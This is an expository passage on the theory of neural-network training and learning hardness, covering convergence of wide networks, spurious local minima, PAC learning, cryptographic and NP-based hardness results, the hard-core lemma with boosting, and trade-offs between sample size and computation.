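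3. In a wide network with random weights, H is close to its average over all random choices. The average has a positive smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, whenever no two inputs are parallel. For two inputs at right angles, λ₀ is 1/2. At 60 degrees it is 1/3, and it approaches 0 as the inputs merge.
4. H changes only when a unit becomes active or inactive on some example. Few random units start close to such a switch, so H hardly changes if every unit's weights move by less than roughly λ₀/n².
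5. The weights do move very little, because many units share the work. Each unit has a small outgoing weight and therefore a small gradient, and the gradients fade as the errors shrink. In total, each unit's weights move by at most about n/(λ₀√m).

Fast convergence keeps the weights near their starting values, which in turn keeps convergence fast. This argument holds if the weights' movement, n/(λ₀√m), is smaller than the tolerance, λ₀/n², so m must exceed about n⁶/λ₀⁴. In the full bound, the required m also grows as the allowed probability of an unlucky initialization shrinks.

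The result from Du and colleagues answers the hardness results about as directly as one could ask. It covers any labels of bounded size, including random ones, and the required width and number of steps are both polynomial in n and 1/λ₀. They also extend the proof to training both layers, with slightly more width. However, two nearly identical inputs make λ₀ tiny, and the guarantee then requires an enormous network. This dependence on λ₀ is also consistent with the observation that noise images, which are further apart, are easier to fit.

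The theorem requires impractically wide networks. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR10, n⁶ is about 10²⁸ hidden units, even before dividing by λ₀⁴. Zhang and colleagues' network with 512 hidden units classified 99.34% of its randomly labelled training images correctly. The comparison is rough because the theorem concerns squared error, not classification accuracy, but the widths differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude, so the theorem doesn't explain why this network trained so well. Du and colleagues expected better techniques to reduce the bound. In their experiments on 1,000 random points with 1,000 inputs each, wider networks converged faster and their weights moved less, as the proof predicts.

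There is also some doubt about whether successful networks work this way. The cleanest proof of convergence covers networks whose weights barely move, a regime that researchers call *lazy training*. Such a network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. Zhao warns that a theorem about this regime may explain convergence without explaining how networks learn features. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, cite a comparison on CIFAR10 in which a standard deep network reached 96% accuracy and the infinitely wide linear approximation reached 77%.

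### How much width is enough

With less width, gradient descent can get stuck in a *spurious local minimum*, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, though a better one exists. This can happen even with a single unit. Safran and Shamir had earlier shown that for some data sets, a random start almost certainly lies in the basin of a bad minimum when there are many inputs.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, then studied a much easier problem. The inputs are normally distributed, and the targets come from a network of k ReLU units whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The trained network has the same form, with all outgoing weights equal to 1, so with k units it can match the target exactly. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of the two networks'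 sizes, up to 20 units. The table gives the share of runs verified to have ended at a spurious local minimum.

| Units in the target (k) | Trained network with k units | With k + 1 units | With k + 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

At k = 20, with no extra units, 94% of runs got stuck. The stuck networks had usually learned most of the target. At k = 6, for example, five of the six units nearly matched five of the target's units, but the sixth pointed in the wrong direction, and no small adjustment could fix it.

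A computer can only bring the slope close to zero, so these points might have been on very flat slopes and not near true minima. Safran and Shamir ruled this out with a computer-assisted proof. They used exact arithmetic to check that, at each point, the slope was tiny, the loss curved upwards in every direction and the loss was well above zero. Together these facts imply that there is a true local minimum very close by, and that it isn't the global one. Safran and Shamir also proved that when there are enough inputs, almost every randomly chosen target network of these sizes has such minima.

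These results give both sides some support. Gradient descent fails most of the time on an easy-looking problem when the network is exactly as large as it needs to be, but Safran and Shamir found no failures with two extra units. However, the failure rate with one extra unit climbs to 49.1% by k = 19, which suggests that larger targets may need more than two. The results also concern gradient descent, not intractability in general. Even at a failure rate of 94%, gradient descent would need only about 17 restarts on average to succeed. The extra units are counted relative to the target network. No network in the experiment is wide relative to its data, because the loss is an average over infinitely many inputs.

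*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of this pattern. It describes several infinite families of symmetric spurious minima and proves that adding one unit, or two for some families, turns them into saddle points, where the loss decreases in some direction. The proof covers networks with far more than 20 units, but only for these families.

Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, proved a similar result for all local minima, with the activation z² in place of ReLU. If the number of hidden units k satisfies k(k + 1)/2 > n, every local minimum is global and every saddle point has a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so gradient descent from a random start can find a global minimum. This requires k to be at least about √(2n), so 316 units are enough for 50,000 examples.

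The proof relies on a spare unit. If the weight vectors of the k units are not independent, so that some combination of them cancels out, this activation allows the weights to be rearranged so that one unit has zero weights and the network still computes the same function. That unit's weights can then change in any direction. At a local minimum, no direction lowers the loss, and the minimum must then be global because the loss is convex in terms of products of weights. The proof must also show that the weight vectors are never independent at a local minimum. Independent vectors would have to satisfy k(k + 1)/2 conditions, but the n examples supply only n free quantities. Du and Lee add a small random term to the loss so that these conditions can't hold by coincidence.

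The theorem assumes that all outgoing weights are fixed at 1 and that the loss includes weight decay, and the minimum is that of a slightly altered loss. This minimum need not be zero, because the network's output is a sum of squares and cannot fit a target of −1 at any width. The theorem describes the shape of the loss, not how many steps gradient descent takes. If there are at least as many hidden units as inputs, Du and Lee can drop the random term, whatever the number of examples. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, in its setting, a certain fraction of that width is enough to reach the global minimum.

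Researchers have greatly reduced the width required for ReLU networks since the n⁶ bound, and *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) recounts some of the steps. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed in 2020 that it is enough for the number of weights to exceed the square of the number of examples. For CIFAR10, that means 2.5 billion weights, or about a million hidden units. In the same year, Ji and Telgarsky reduced the width to a power of log n for a common classification loss, using a property of one-hidden-layer networks that deep networks lack.

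The smallest widths in recent work depend on assumptions about the data or the target. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that a width of order log n is enough, with high probability, if the inputs have so many dimensions that they are nearly uncorrelated. A rough count makes this plausible. If all inputs are at right angles, a unit can change its output on one example without affecting the others, so each example needs only one unit that is active on it and has an outgoing weight of the right sign. A random unit meets both conditions with probability 1/4, so with 50,000 examples and 38 random units, the expected number of examples without a suitable unit is less than one. But 50,000 inputs can only be at right angles if each has at least 50,000 dimensions, so the network still has far more weights than examples.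 Photographs are also much more correlated with each other than the result assumes.

Other results assume a simple target. ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so two ReLU units can represent any linear function, and *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers finds such a representation from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. Zeng and Gu (2025), in *Optimization and generalization analysis for two-layer physics-informed neural networks without over-parametrization*, study networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation. Under assumptions about the solution, the width these networks need depends on the problem and the desired accuracy but not on the number of examples. For networks with no activation function, *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) requires a width roughly proportional to the dimension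 of the data. By contrast, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) requires the width of deep ReLU networks to grow polynomially with the depth, the number of inputs and the number of examples.

None of these theorems guarantees success for the 512-unit network that fit random labels, but an older result comes close. According to Du and colleagues, Soudry and Carmon showed in 2016 that if the first layer has at least as many weights as there are examples, the training error is zero at every local minimum where the loss is smooth. The 512-unit network has about 24 first-layer weights per example. However, the loss of a ReLU network has kinks, and it is hard to prove that gradient descent ends at a smooth point. The practical case for size is therefore stronger than the mathematical one, because wide networks of realistic size train easily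 in experiments, while the proofs so far need either much larger networks or more convenient data.

### What zero loss leaves unproved

Training a wide network to zero loss doesn't show that a smaller one could reach it. Deciding whether two hidden units would be enough remains just as hard.

Networks with zero loss can also make different predictions on new inputs, as the two small networks did at x = 3 after fitting the same three points. Zhang and colleagues found that training stayed easy with random labels, even though prediction was impossible. They conclude that the reasons training is easy must differ from the reasons trained networks predict well.

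Extra width can make an arbitrary exact fit to the training data less accurate on new data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) compares gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until some fit the training data. On matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, the solutions from guess and check predict worse as the network gets wider, while those from gradient descent continue to predict well.

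## Whether the difficulty returns on new data

In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a standard mathematical definition of good prediction on new inputs. An unknown target function labels each input 0 or 1. The learner is given random inputs with their labels and a class of functions that contains the target, such as all the functions a certain kind of network can compute. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a predictor that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. It must succeed for every target in the class and every distribution of inputs, and both the learner and its predictor must run in polynomial time.

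A shortage of data is not the main obstacle. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set of predictors, H, that includes the target. If it finds one that fits

m = (1/ε)·(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

random examples, that predictor meets the goal. The size of H matters only through its logarithm, so polynomially many examples are enough to learn any polynomial-size circuit, as Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, points out. Finding a circuit that fits them may take exponential time, though. A learner that is free to output a larger model might avoid that search.

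### Changing the form of the answer

*Proper* learning requires the predictor to belong to the same class as the target, while *improper* learning allows any predictor that runs quickly. For example, training a wide network on data that a small network could fit is improper learning.

This freedom can matter a lot when learning logical formulas. A three-term DNF formula is an OR of three terms, each an AND of variables or their negations, such as (p and q) or r or s. Proper learning of these formulas is hard because a fast proper learner could be used to decide whether a graph's points can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, which is an NP-complete problem.

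The reduction uses one variable per point. Each point becomes an example labelled 1, with a 0 in that point's position and 1s elsewhere. Each line becomes an example labelled 0, with 0s at its two ends and 1s elsewhere. A valid colouring gives a formula with one term per colour. The term for red is the AND of the variables of all points that aren't red. It is true on every red point's example and false on every line's example, because every line has at least one end that isn't red.

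Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples gives a valid colouring, in which each point's colour is a term that is true on its example. If two joined points shared a term, that term could not contain either point's variable or any negation, so it would also be true on the example for the line between them. But that example is labelled 0, so the formula would not fit. A fast proper learner would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers think is impossible.

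An improper learner can avoid this by using a different kind of formula. The formula above equals (p or r or s) and (q or r or s). In the same way, every three-term DNF formula equals an AND of clauses, each of which takes one item from each term. The learner starts with the AND of all possible clauses of up to three items and deletes every clause that is false on an example labelled 1. It never deletes a clause that belongs to the target, so the final formula fits all the examples. With 20 variables, there are at most 40³ = 64,000 clauses to check. However, for ε = δ = 0.01, the formula for m now gives about 4.4 million examples instead of 7,000.

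Changing the form matters here because making the formula longer within the same form doesn't help much. Servedio cites a proof that, under the same assumption about NP, no fast learner restricted to 100-term DNF formulas can reach 51% accuracy on all two-term targets. The improper method also becomes slow as the target grows, since its running time for k terms is about n raised to a multiple of k. Nobody has found a faster method for constant k in the four decades since Valiant's paper.

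### Functions that look random

Valiant also noted that some classes are hard to learn whatever form the output takes. A family of *pseudorandom functions* contains one function for each secret key. A small circuit with the key built in can compute each function. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the function from a truly random one, even if the algorithm can choose inputs and see their labels. A truly random function assigns every input a label by coin toss. Pseudorandom families exist if *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on a random input. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist (a proof would imply P ≠ NP), but much of cryptography depends on them.

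Pseudorandom functions cannot have an efficient learner, for the following reason.

1. Suppose a fast learner reaches 90% accuracy on every function in the family.
2. Take an unknown function that is either pseudorandom or truly random. Run the learner on some of its values, then test the resulting predictor on 100 fresh inputs.
3. If the function is pseudorandom, the predictor gets about 90 of them right.
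4. If the function is truly random, the fresh labels are coin tosses unrelated to anything in the sample, so the predictor gets about 50 right.
5. The score therefore reveals which kind of function it is, in polynomial time. This contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

The argument does not depend on the form of the predictor, so it covers networks of any depth and any polynomial width. It holds even when the inputs are uniformly random, and even when the learner can choose them. It also doesn't require 90% accuracy, since a predictor with 51% accuracy would be enough to distinguish the function from a random one after about 40,000 test inputs. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the same argument to show that even a single threshold unit, applied repeatedly to its own output, can be impossible to learn efficiently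 from its final answers.

By the formula for m, about 9,300 examples are enough to determine a function with a 128-bit key to within 1% error. But if the function is secure, there is no practical way to find the key among roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A wide network could easily fit all 9,300 examples, but the extra width would not help it predict, and it would do no better than guessing on new inputs. This is much like what happened with the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, except that the labels here follow a rule that a small circuit can compute.

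### Hard functions in small networks

A circuit for a pseudorandom function might be much more complicated than a typical network. Michael Kearns and Valiant found hard-to-learn functions in simpler classes by using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make training data without the secret, by encrypting chosen messages and labeling each encrypted version with the original. A learner that could use this data to predict the originals of new encrypted messages would break the encryption.

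A toy version of the RSA system, with the primes 5 and 11, shows how this works. The public number is 5 × 11 = 55. To encrypt a message, one cubes it and takes the remainder after division by 55. The message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13. To decrypt, one raises 13 to the power 27 and takes the remainder after division by 55, which gives back 7. The exponent 27 is computed from the two primes, so it stays secret as long as nobody can factor the public number. Real systems use primes with hundreds of digits.

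Raising a number to a large power normally takes a deep circuit, but Kearns and Valiant moved most of the computation into the input. The learner receives the remainders of 13, 13², 13⁴, 13⁸ and 13¹⁶, which are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31, instead of 13 alone. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, decryption only requires multiplying 31, 36, 4 and 13 and taking the remainder. Anyone can compute the extra inputs from the encrypted message, so supplying them can't make learning easier, but the remaining function needs only a shallow circuit.

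Kearns and Valiant used similar methods to show that circuits with a constant number of layers of majority gates are hard to learn. A majority gate is a threshold unit with equal weights, so these circuits are neural networks. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold later proved that five layers are enough to compute pseudorandom functions, if factoring is hard.

Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov reduced the number of layers to two. A threshold unit outputs 1 on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a *halfspace*, so the AND of several units outputs 1 only where their halfspaces intersect. Blum and Rivest's network with an AND output is the case of two halfspaces. Klivans and Sherstov used an encryption system whose decryption function is an AND of tests on quadratic expressions. Adding the products of pairs of inputs turns each quadratic test into a halfspace, the same step that made Blum and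 Rivest's XOR example easy. If finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices is as hard as they assume, no efficient learner of any kind can handle intersections of n^c halfspaces, for any constant c > 0.

Later work, based on other assumptions, covers any number of halfspaces that grows with n, however slowly, but not a fixed number such as two. For two halfspaces, the results Servedio collects rule out only learners whose output is restricted, for example to a function of some fixed number of halfspaces. The difficulty of Blum and Rivest's small network may therefore disappear when the learner can output anything, but it very probably remains for slightly larger networks.

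### Networks with random weights

The hard networks above have carefully designed weights, whereas the weights of a trained network often look more like random numbers. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, proved that common properties of random-looking weights are unlikely to make learning easy for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their networks have about log²(n) hidden units, and each incoming weight is drawn from a normal distribution, drawn from a uniform distribution, or set to r or −r with equal probability. The outgoing weights are all 1, and the final output is clipped to lie between 0 and 1. No efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks on every distribution of inputs, even if it only has to bring the average squared error down to 0.1, so no property shared by most such networks can guarantee efficient learning.

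A random logical formula with far more clauses than variables almost certainly has no satisfying assignment. The result assumes that, if the clauses are long enough, no fast algorithm can distinguish such formulas from satisfiable ones. This assumption is plausible but less well supported than those behind widely used encryption. Servedio reports that a stronger assumption of the same type, proposed in 2014, soon turned out to be false.

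The main idea of the proof is that multiplying a weight by a number and dividing its input by the same number leaves their product unchanged. A weight of −1 with an input of 6 gives −6, and so does a weight of −0.5 with an input of 12. Daniely and Vardi start from hard networks whose nonzero weights are all 1 or −1. If the multiplier is random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the new weight has the same distribution whether the old one was 1 or −1. Someone who doesn't know a hard network's weights can therefore make it look like a random network by transforming the inputs. The full proof does this with a random matrix.

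The disguise moves the unusual structure from the weights into the inputs. Daniely and Vardi's definition lets an adversary choose the input distribution after seeing the weights, and their proof uses this. The result is strong evidence that random-looking weights aren't enough to make learning easy, but much weaker evidence about random networks whose inputs are unrelated to their weights.

### Hard cores and boosting

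Some functions are only slightly hard, meaning that efficient predictors get most inputs right but never all of them. Suppose every circuit with at most s gates is wrong on at least 1% of inputs. Different circuits could be wrong on different inputs, but Russell Impagliazzo's *hard-core lemma* (1995) shows that there is a single set, containing a constant fraction of all inputs, on which every somewhat smaller circuit barely beats guessing. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) notes that such circuits can barely distinguish the function's values on this set from random bits.

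If the hard core contains 2% of all inputs and a circuit can only guess there, the circuit is wrong on about half of them, which accounts for the whole 1% error. Impagliazzo's original proof gave a set half that size, and Thomas Holenstein later obtained the full 2%. For a pseudorandom function, the hard core is essentially the entire input space.

The usual proof uses *boosting*, which combines many weak predictors into an accurate one. Suppose that for every weighting of the inputs, some small circuit is right on 60% of the total weight. Its advantage over guessing is then γ = 0.1.

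1. Give every input a weight of 1, and find a circuit that is right on 60% of the total.
2. Multiply the weight of each input it got wrong by √(0.6/0.4), about 1.22, and divide the other weights by the same number. The total falls by about 2%.
3. Repeat this for T rounds, each time with a new circuit for the current weights, and let the T circuits vote.
4. If the vote is wrong on some input, at least half the circuits were wrong there. That input's weight went up at least as often as it went down, so it is still at least 1. The fraction of inputs on which the vote is wrong is therefore no more than the average weight.

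The general bound on this fraction is exp(−2γ²T). With γ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after T = ln(100)/0.02, or about 230 rounds. With γ = 0.01, it takes about 23,000 rounds.

The hard-core lemma follows by contradiction. If there were no hard core, every large set of inputs would have a small circuit with advantage γ. Boosting would combine these into one larger circuit with less than 1% error, but no such circuit exists. AdaBoost, the method above, doesn't quite work here because it can concentrate the weight on very few inputs, while the assumption guarantees circuits only for large sets. An input that the first 50 circuits all get wrong ends up with about 25,000 times its initial weight. The proof needs a *smooth* booster, which limits the weight on any single input. Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio pointed out this connection between boosting and the lemma, and *Universal Hardness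 From Masking Channels* (2026) lists boosting as one of the main routes to the lemma, along with an argument by Noam Nisan from game theory.

Since the combined circuit contains many small ones, the proof gives a hard core only for circuits much smaller than s. The best version, given in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025), covers circuits of size about s·γ²/log(1/δ), where δ is now the minimum error, here 1%. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) proved in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* that a loss proportional to γ² is unavoidable. Their proof starts with the majority function, which outputs whichever value most of its k input bits have. With 101 bits, any single bit agrees with the majority about 54% of the time. For every set that contains a constant fraction of inputs, some single bit still gives an advantage of order 1/√k. Yet a predictor that reads half the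 bits is right less than 80% of the time when k is large. A function can thus have many very weak predictors even though a much larger predictor still gets it wrong on many inputs.

A hard core always depends on a limit on circuit size, because any function of n bits has a circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates that computes it exactly. For 20 bits that is around 50,000 gates, which is easy to build, but for 300 bits it is about 10⁸⁸, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Added complexity can therefore always remove this difficulty in principle, but for inputs of realistic length the lemma doesn't guarantee that a feasible increase will be enough.

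### The lowest loss on pseudorandom data

Language models output probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and training rewards them for giving high probability to the text that occurs. Their usual loss is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives to the data. The loss is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) studies what happens when such a model learns from a *pseudorandom generator*, which expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits.

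Suppose the generator turns 128-bit seeds into strings of a million bits. A model with unlimited computing power could give each string its true probability and achieve a loss of about 128 bits, while a model that treats every bit as a fair coin toss has a loss of a million bits. Fortnow proved that any efficient model that does at least as well as coin tossing must assign almost exactly the same probabilities as coin tossing. In effect, no efficient model can get its loss below a million bits.

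The proof compares the model's loss on a string with the loss from coin tossing, and the difference is easy to compute. On truly random strings, the model can't do better than coin tossing on average. If it did noticeably better on pseudorandom strings, computing the difference would distinguish the two kinds of string. The proof assumes that the model never gives any string an extremely small probability. Fortnow argues that neural networks normally satisfy this assumption, and he proves a slightly weaker version of the result without it.

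Because every string here has a fresh seed, no efficient model predicts well, whatever its weights. For pseudorandom functions, by contrast, a small accurate model exists but no efficient learner can find it. Fortnow also gives an example closer to the pseudorandom function case, in which the data are pairs of a message and its encryption under a fixed key. A model with the key in its weights would reach the lowest possible loss, but finding those weights would break the encryption.

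Fortnow concludes from his theorem that a model need not fail on a process too complex to predict, because it can treat the part it can't predict as random. That seems right for tasks where good probabilities are enough, such as predicting the next word. Treating that part as random is less helpful when someone needs the correct answer. For example, a model that treats a million pseudorandom bits as fair coin tosses doesn't recover the seed that generated them.

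### Whether natural data contain such functions

The most common reply to these results is that natural data, such as photographs and sentences, aren't encrypted messages. Zhao makes this point about Klivans and Sherstov's theorem, whose difficult inputs are encryptions of random messages. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) similarly observes that hard learning problems are easy to construct from cryptography, but the concern in learning theory is whether natural problems are hard.

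Good evidence supports this reply. Zhang and colleagues' networks did far better than guessing on new photographs after training on true labels, so those labels clearly follow patterns that the networks can learn. Theory also shows that simpler inputs can make learning easier. If each bit of the input is an independent coin toss, a term of 20 variables in a DNF formula is true on only about one input in a million, so a learner can ignore long terms with little loss of accuracy. DNF formulas with polynomially many terms can then be learned in time n raised to a multiple of log(n/ε). Without assumptions about the inputs, the best known running time is exponential in roughly the cube root of n.

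*Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of the reply precise. The standard definition of PAC learning includes distributions of inputs that no efficient process could generate, which presumably don't occur in practice. The paper constructs a class of functions that takes exponentially many examples to learn under the standard definition but has a polynomial-time learner if some efficient process generates the inputs. Every function in the class is 0 outside a certain large set and arbitrary inside it. An efficient process that often produces points in this set must keep repeating a small number of them, so the learner memorises the labels it sees there and answers 0 everywhere else.

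But this class is artificial, and its functions are too complicated for small circuits to compute. For functions with small circuits, the same separation depends on an unproved conjecture and the existence of one-way functions. More importantly, requiring inputs that are easy to generate does not exclude pseudorandom functions, which are hard to learn even when the inputs are coin tosses. The reply therefore also needs an assumption about the functions that label natural data. This difficulty is closely tied to cryptography. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed in 1993 that if one-way functions don't exist, every class has an efficient learner that succeeds on average over targets, provided that an efficient process generates the inputs.

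Some hardness results show only that a hard target exists. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent cannot learn all ReLU networks of width proportional to n in polynomially many steps, because these networks include the parity functions, but notes that most targets may still be easy. Cryptographic results are stronger because, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out, they make learning hard on average over a distribution of targets. That paper instead derives lower bounds from NP-hardness by also limiting the number of examples. In the cryptographic results, however, a random key defines the distribution, and there is no obvious reason to expect targets in nature to be distributed the same way.

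Functions that nobody designed to be secret can also be hard to learn. One example is a function that depends on only k of its n input bits, when those bits are independent fair coin tosses. The fastest known learner takes about n^(0.6k) steps, which is 10¹⁸ for n = 1,000 and k = 10. The difficulty is finding which ten bits matter, and some scientific data could plausibly have this form. Real data often contain clues that coin tosses don't, such as correlations between single inputs and the label, but no theorem guarantees them.

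On balance, the reply explains why cryptographic hardness doesn't prevent networks from recognising photographs or writing sentences. It shows that the hard part of a natural task doesn't cover most inputs, but such a part may still exist. A network with 99% accuracy may fail on the other 1% because it is too small, because it has seen too few examples, because some labels are wrong, or because the task has a hard part on which no network of practical size would do much better than guessing. Test accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases.

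## Whether more data removes the difficulty

For a pseudorandom function, extra examples never make fast learning possible. Some other problems have a fast learner, but it seems to need many more examples than a slow one. The three-term DNF formulas in the previous section look like such a case, because the fast method's guarantee required hundreds of times more examples. But nobody has proved that every fast learner needs the extra examples, and Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997) pointed out in *Computational Sample Complexity* that a better one might not. They then constructed artificial problems in which a fast learner provably needs more data, if one-way functions exist. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, by Blanc, Koch, Strassle and Tan, was the first work to derive such a trade-off from the hardness of NP instead of from cryptography.

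### The number of examples a class needs

The formula for m in the previous section depends on the number of possible predictors, so it can't be used when there are infinitely many. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of functions is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

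For example, the class of functions that label a number 1 if it is at or above some cutoff, and 0 otherwise, has VC dimension 1, although it contains infinitely many functions. Choosing the cutoff can give any single number either label, but no cutoff labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0, so the class shatters no pair. If computing time doesn't matter, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to the VC dimension.

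### Examples that reveal a solution

The new trade-off uses satisfiability. Let φ be a logical formula with n variables. If φ is satisfiable, the construction takes its first satisfying assignment in numerical order, written as a string of n bits. An error-correcting code turns this string into a longer one of cn bits, where c is a constant. A fast decoder can recover the original string even if a small fraction of the longer one is wrong.

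The class has one function for each formula. Each input is a formula and a position i. The function for φ outputs the i-th bit of the encoded assignment if the formula in the input is φ, and 0 otherwise. If φ has no satisfying assignment, its function is 0 everywhere.

The formula (p or q) and (not-p or r) and (not-q or not-r) has two satisfying assignments, written in the order p, q, r: 010 and 101. The first is 010. A simple code adds three check bits, p + q, p + r and q + r, where a sum of 2 counts as 0.

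| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | p | q | r | p + q | p + r | q + r |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a predictor gets position 2 wrong, it outputs 000101. The checks p + q and q + r then fail while p + r holds, so the decoder identifies q as the wrong bit and corrects it.

With unlimited time, a learner needs only one example labelled 1. Suppose it sees this formula with position 2 and the label 1. Every other function in the class gives 0 on that input, so the learner knows which formula the target belongs to. It tries 000, 001 and 010, finds that 010 works, and can then compute all six labels. If it never sees a 1, it can answer 0 everywhere, because 1s are then probably rare. About 460 examples give it a 99% chance of an error rate of at most 1%, whether the formula has ten variables or a million.

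The VC dimension is 1 for much the same reason. Two inputs with different formulas can't both have the label 1. If they have the same formula, their labels are either both 0 or the two correct bits, so at most two of the four possible labellings occur.

Trying up to 2ⁿ assignments is impractical for large n, but a learner with more examples can instead memorise every input it sees labelled 1 and answer 0 for all others. It can do this without having to solve the formula or detect that the inputs contain one. Only cn inputs can have the label 1, so for a fixed accuracy the number of examples and the running time both grow in proportion to n. If n is 1,000, the code doubles the length, and each example shows a random position for φ, then after 9,200 examples the learner has seen about 99% of the 2,000 positions.

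### Too few examples

Now suppose that a fast learner needs only m examples. Anyone could use it to decide whether φ is satisfiable.

1. Choose m random positions in the encoded assignment.
2. Nobody has solved φ, so the labels at these positions are unknown. Go through all 2^m ways of filling them in.
3. Each time, run the learner on the made-up examples and ask its predictor for the labels at all cn positions.
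4. Decode these labels into an assignment and check whether it satisfies φ. If it does, answer yes. If no attempt succeeds, answer no.

If φ is satisfiable, one attempt gives the learner the right labels, so it will probably return an accurate predictor, and the decoder corrects the remaining errors. If φ is not satisfiable, no assignment passes the check, so the method never wrongly answers yes. Trying every labeling takes 1,024 runs of the learner with 10 examples and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs with 1,000 examples. For a formula with 1,000 variables, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs is no better than trying every assignment.

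A fast learner that needs very few examples would therefore solve SAT quickly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* rules this out in its introduction by assuming P ≠ NP, but its formal result needs RP ≠ NP because the method is randomised. RP contains the problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve if it may sometimes wrongly answer no but never wrongly answers yes. RP lies between P and NP, so RP ≠ NP is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The randomised exponential time hypothesis, which extends the exponential time hypothesis to randomised algorithms, is stronger still.

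| Examples | Time needed to learn | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | Exponential time is enough | None |
| A constant times log n | More than polynomial | RP ≠ NP |
| δn, for some small constant δ | More than 2^(δn) | Randomised exponential time hypothesis |
| A larger constant times n | Proportional to n | None |

Both lower bounds apply to learners that are accurate enough for the decoder to correct their errors. Under the stronger hypothesis, increasing the data by a constant factor cuts the time from exponential to linear. RP ≠ NP alone doesn't exclude a fast learner with (log n)² examples, because such a learner would only make SAT solvable in about n^(log n) steps.

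A fast learner can be made to need even more examples, for instance n¹⁰⁰, while the VC dimension stays at 1. This requires a problem in NP whose evidence has about n¹⁰⁰ bits and for which no method is much faster than trying all possible evidence.

A bigger model or a different architecture doesn't help, because the argument uses only the predictor's outputs. The target functions are very simple. Each compares the formula in the input with φ and looks up a bit, which a decision tree of size proportional to n can do. The difficulty also doesn't depend on an unusual choice of inputs. It remains in a version of the problem where the inputs are uniformly random and every input reveals a bit of the encoded solution, though the VC dimension can then be as high as n.

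### Getting round an old barrier

Previous hardness results for learners with unrestricted predictors had all relied on cryptographic or average-case assumptions. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, gave a reason why it was so difficult to base such results on NP-hardness. The natural approach is to turn each formula into a small program that generates random labelled examples, so that a simple function fits the examples exactly when the formula is satisfiable. They proved that no such reduction exists unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy is a series of classes above NP, based on questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as "is there an x such that, for every y, ...?". It collapses if, beyond some level, adding more alternations produces no new classes. Most researchers think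 it doesn't.

The program that generates the examples can also help to predict their labels. It turns random bits into an input and its label. To predict the label of a new input, one can look for random bits that would have produced that input, then run the program on them. If the labels follow a fixed function, any such bits give the correct label. The labels can therefore be hard to predict only if the program is hard to run backwards, which makes it a kind of one-way function. Applebaum and colleagues showed that a successful reduction that consults the learner in a constant number of rounds would turn any problem in NP that is hard on average into a one-way function, which would be a major breakthrough in cryptography.

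The barrier limits methods of proof. Learning may well be hard anyway, and it is hard if one-way functions exist. The barrier also doesn't cover reductions with an unlimited number of rounds.

The barrier covers reductions of the SAT-based type, but this one works only against learners that use few examples. It gives the learner guessed labels and relies on all m guesses in one batch being right by luck. With many more examples, a correct batch would be too unlikely and the reduction would fail, as the barrier implies it must.

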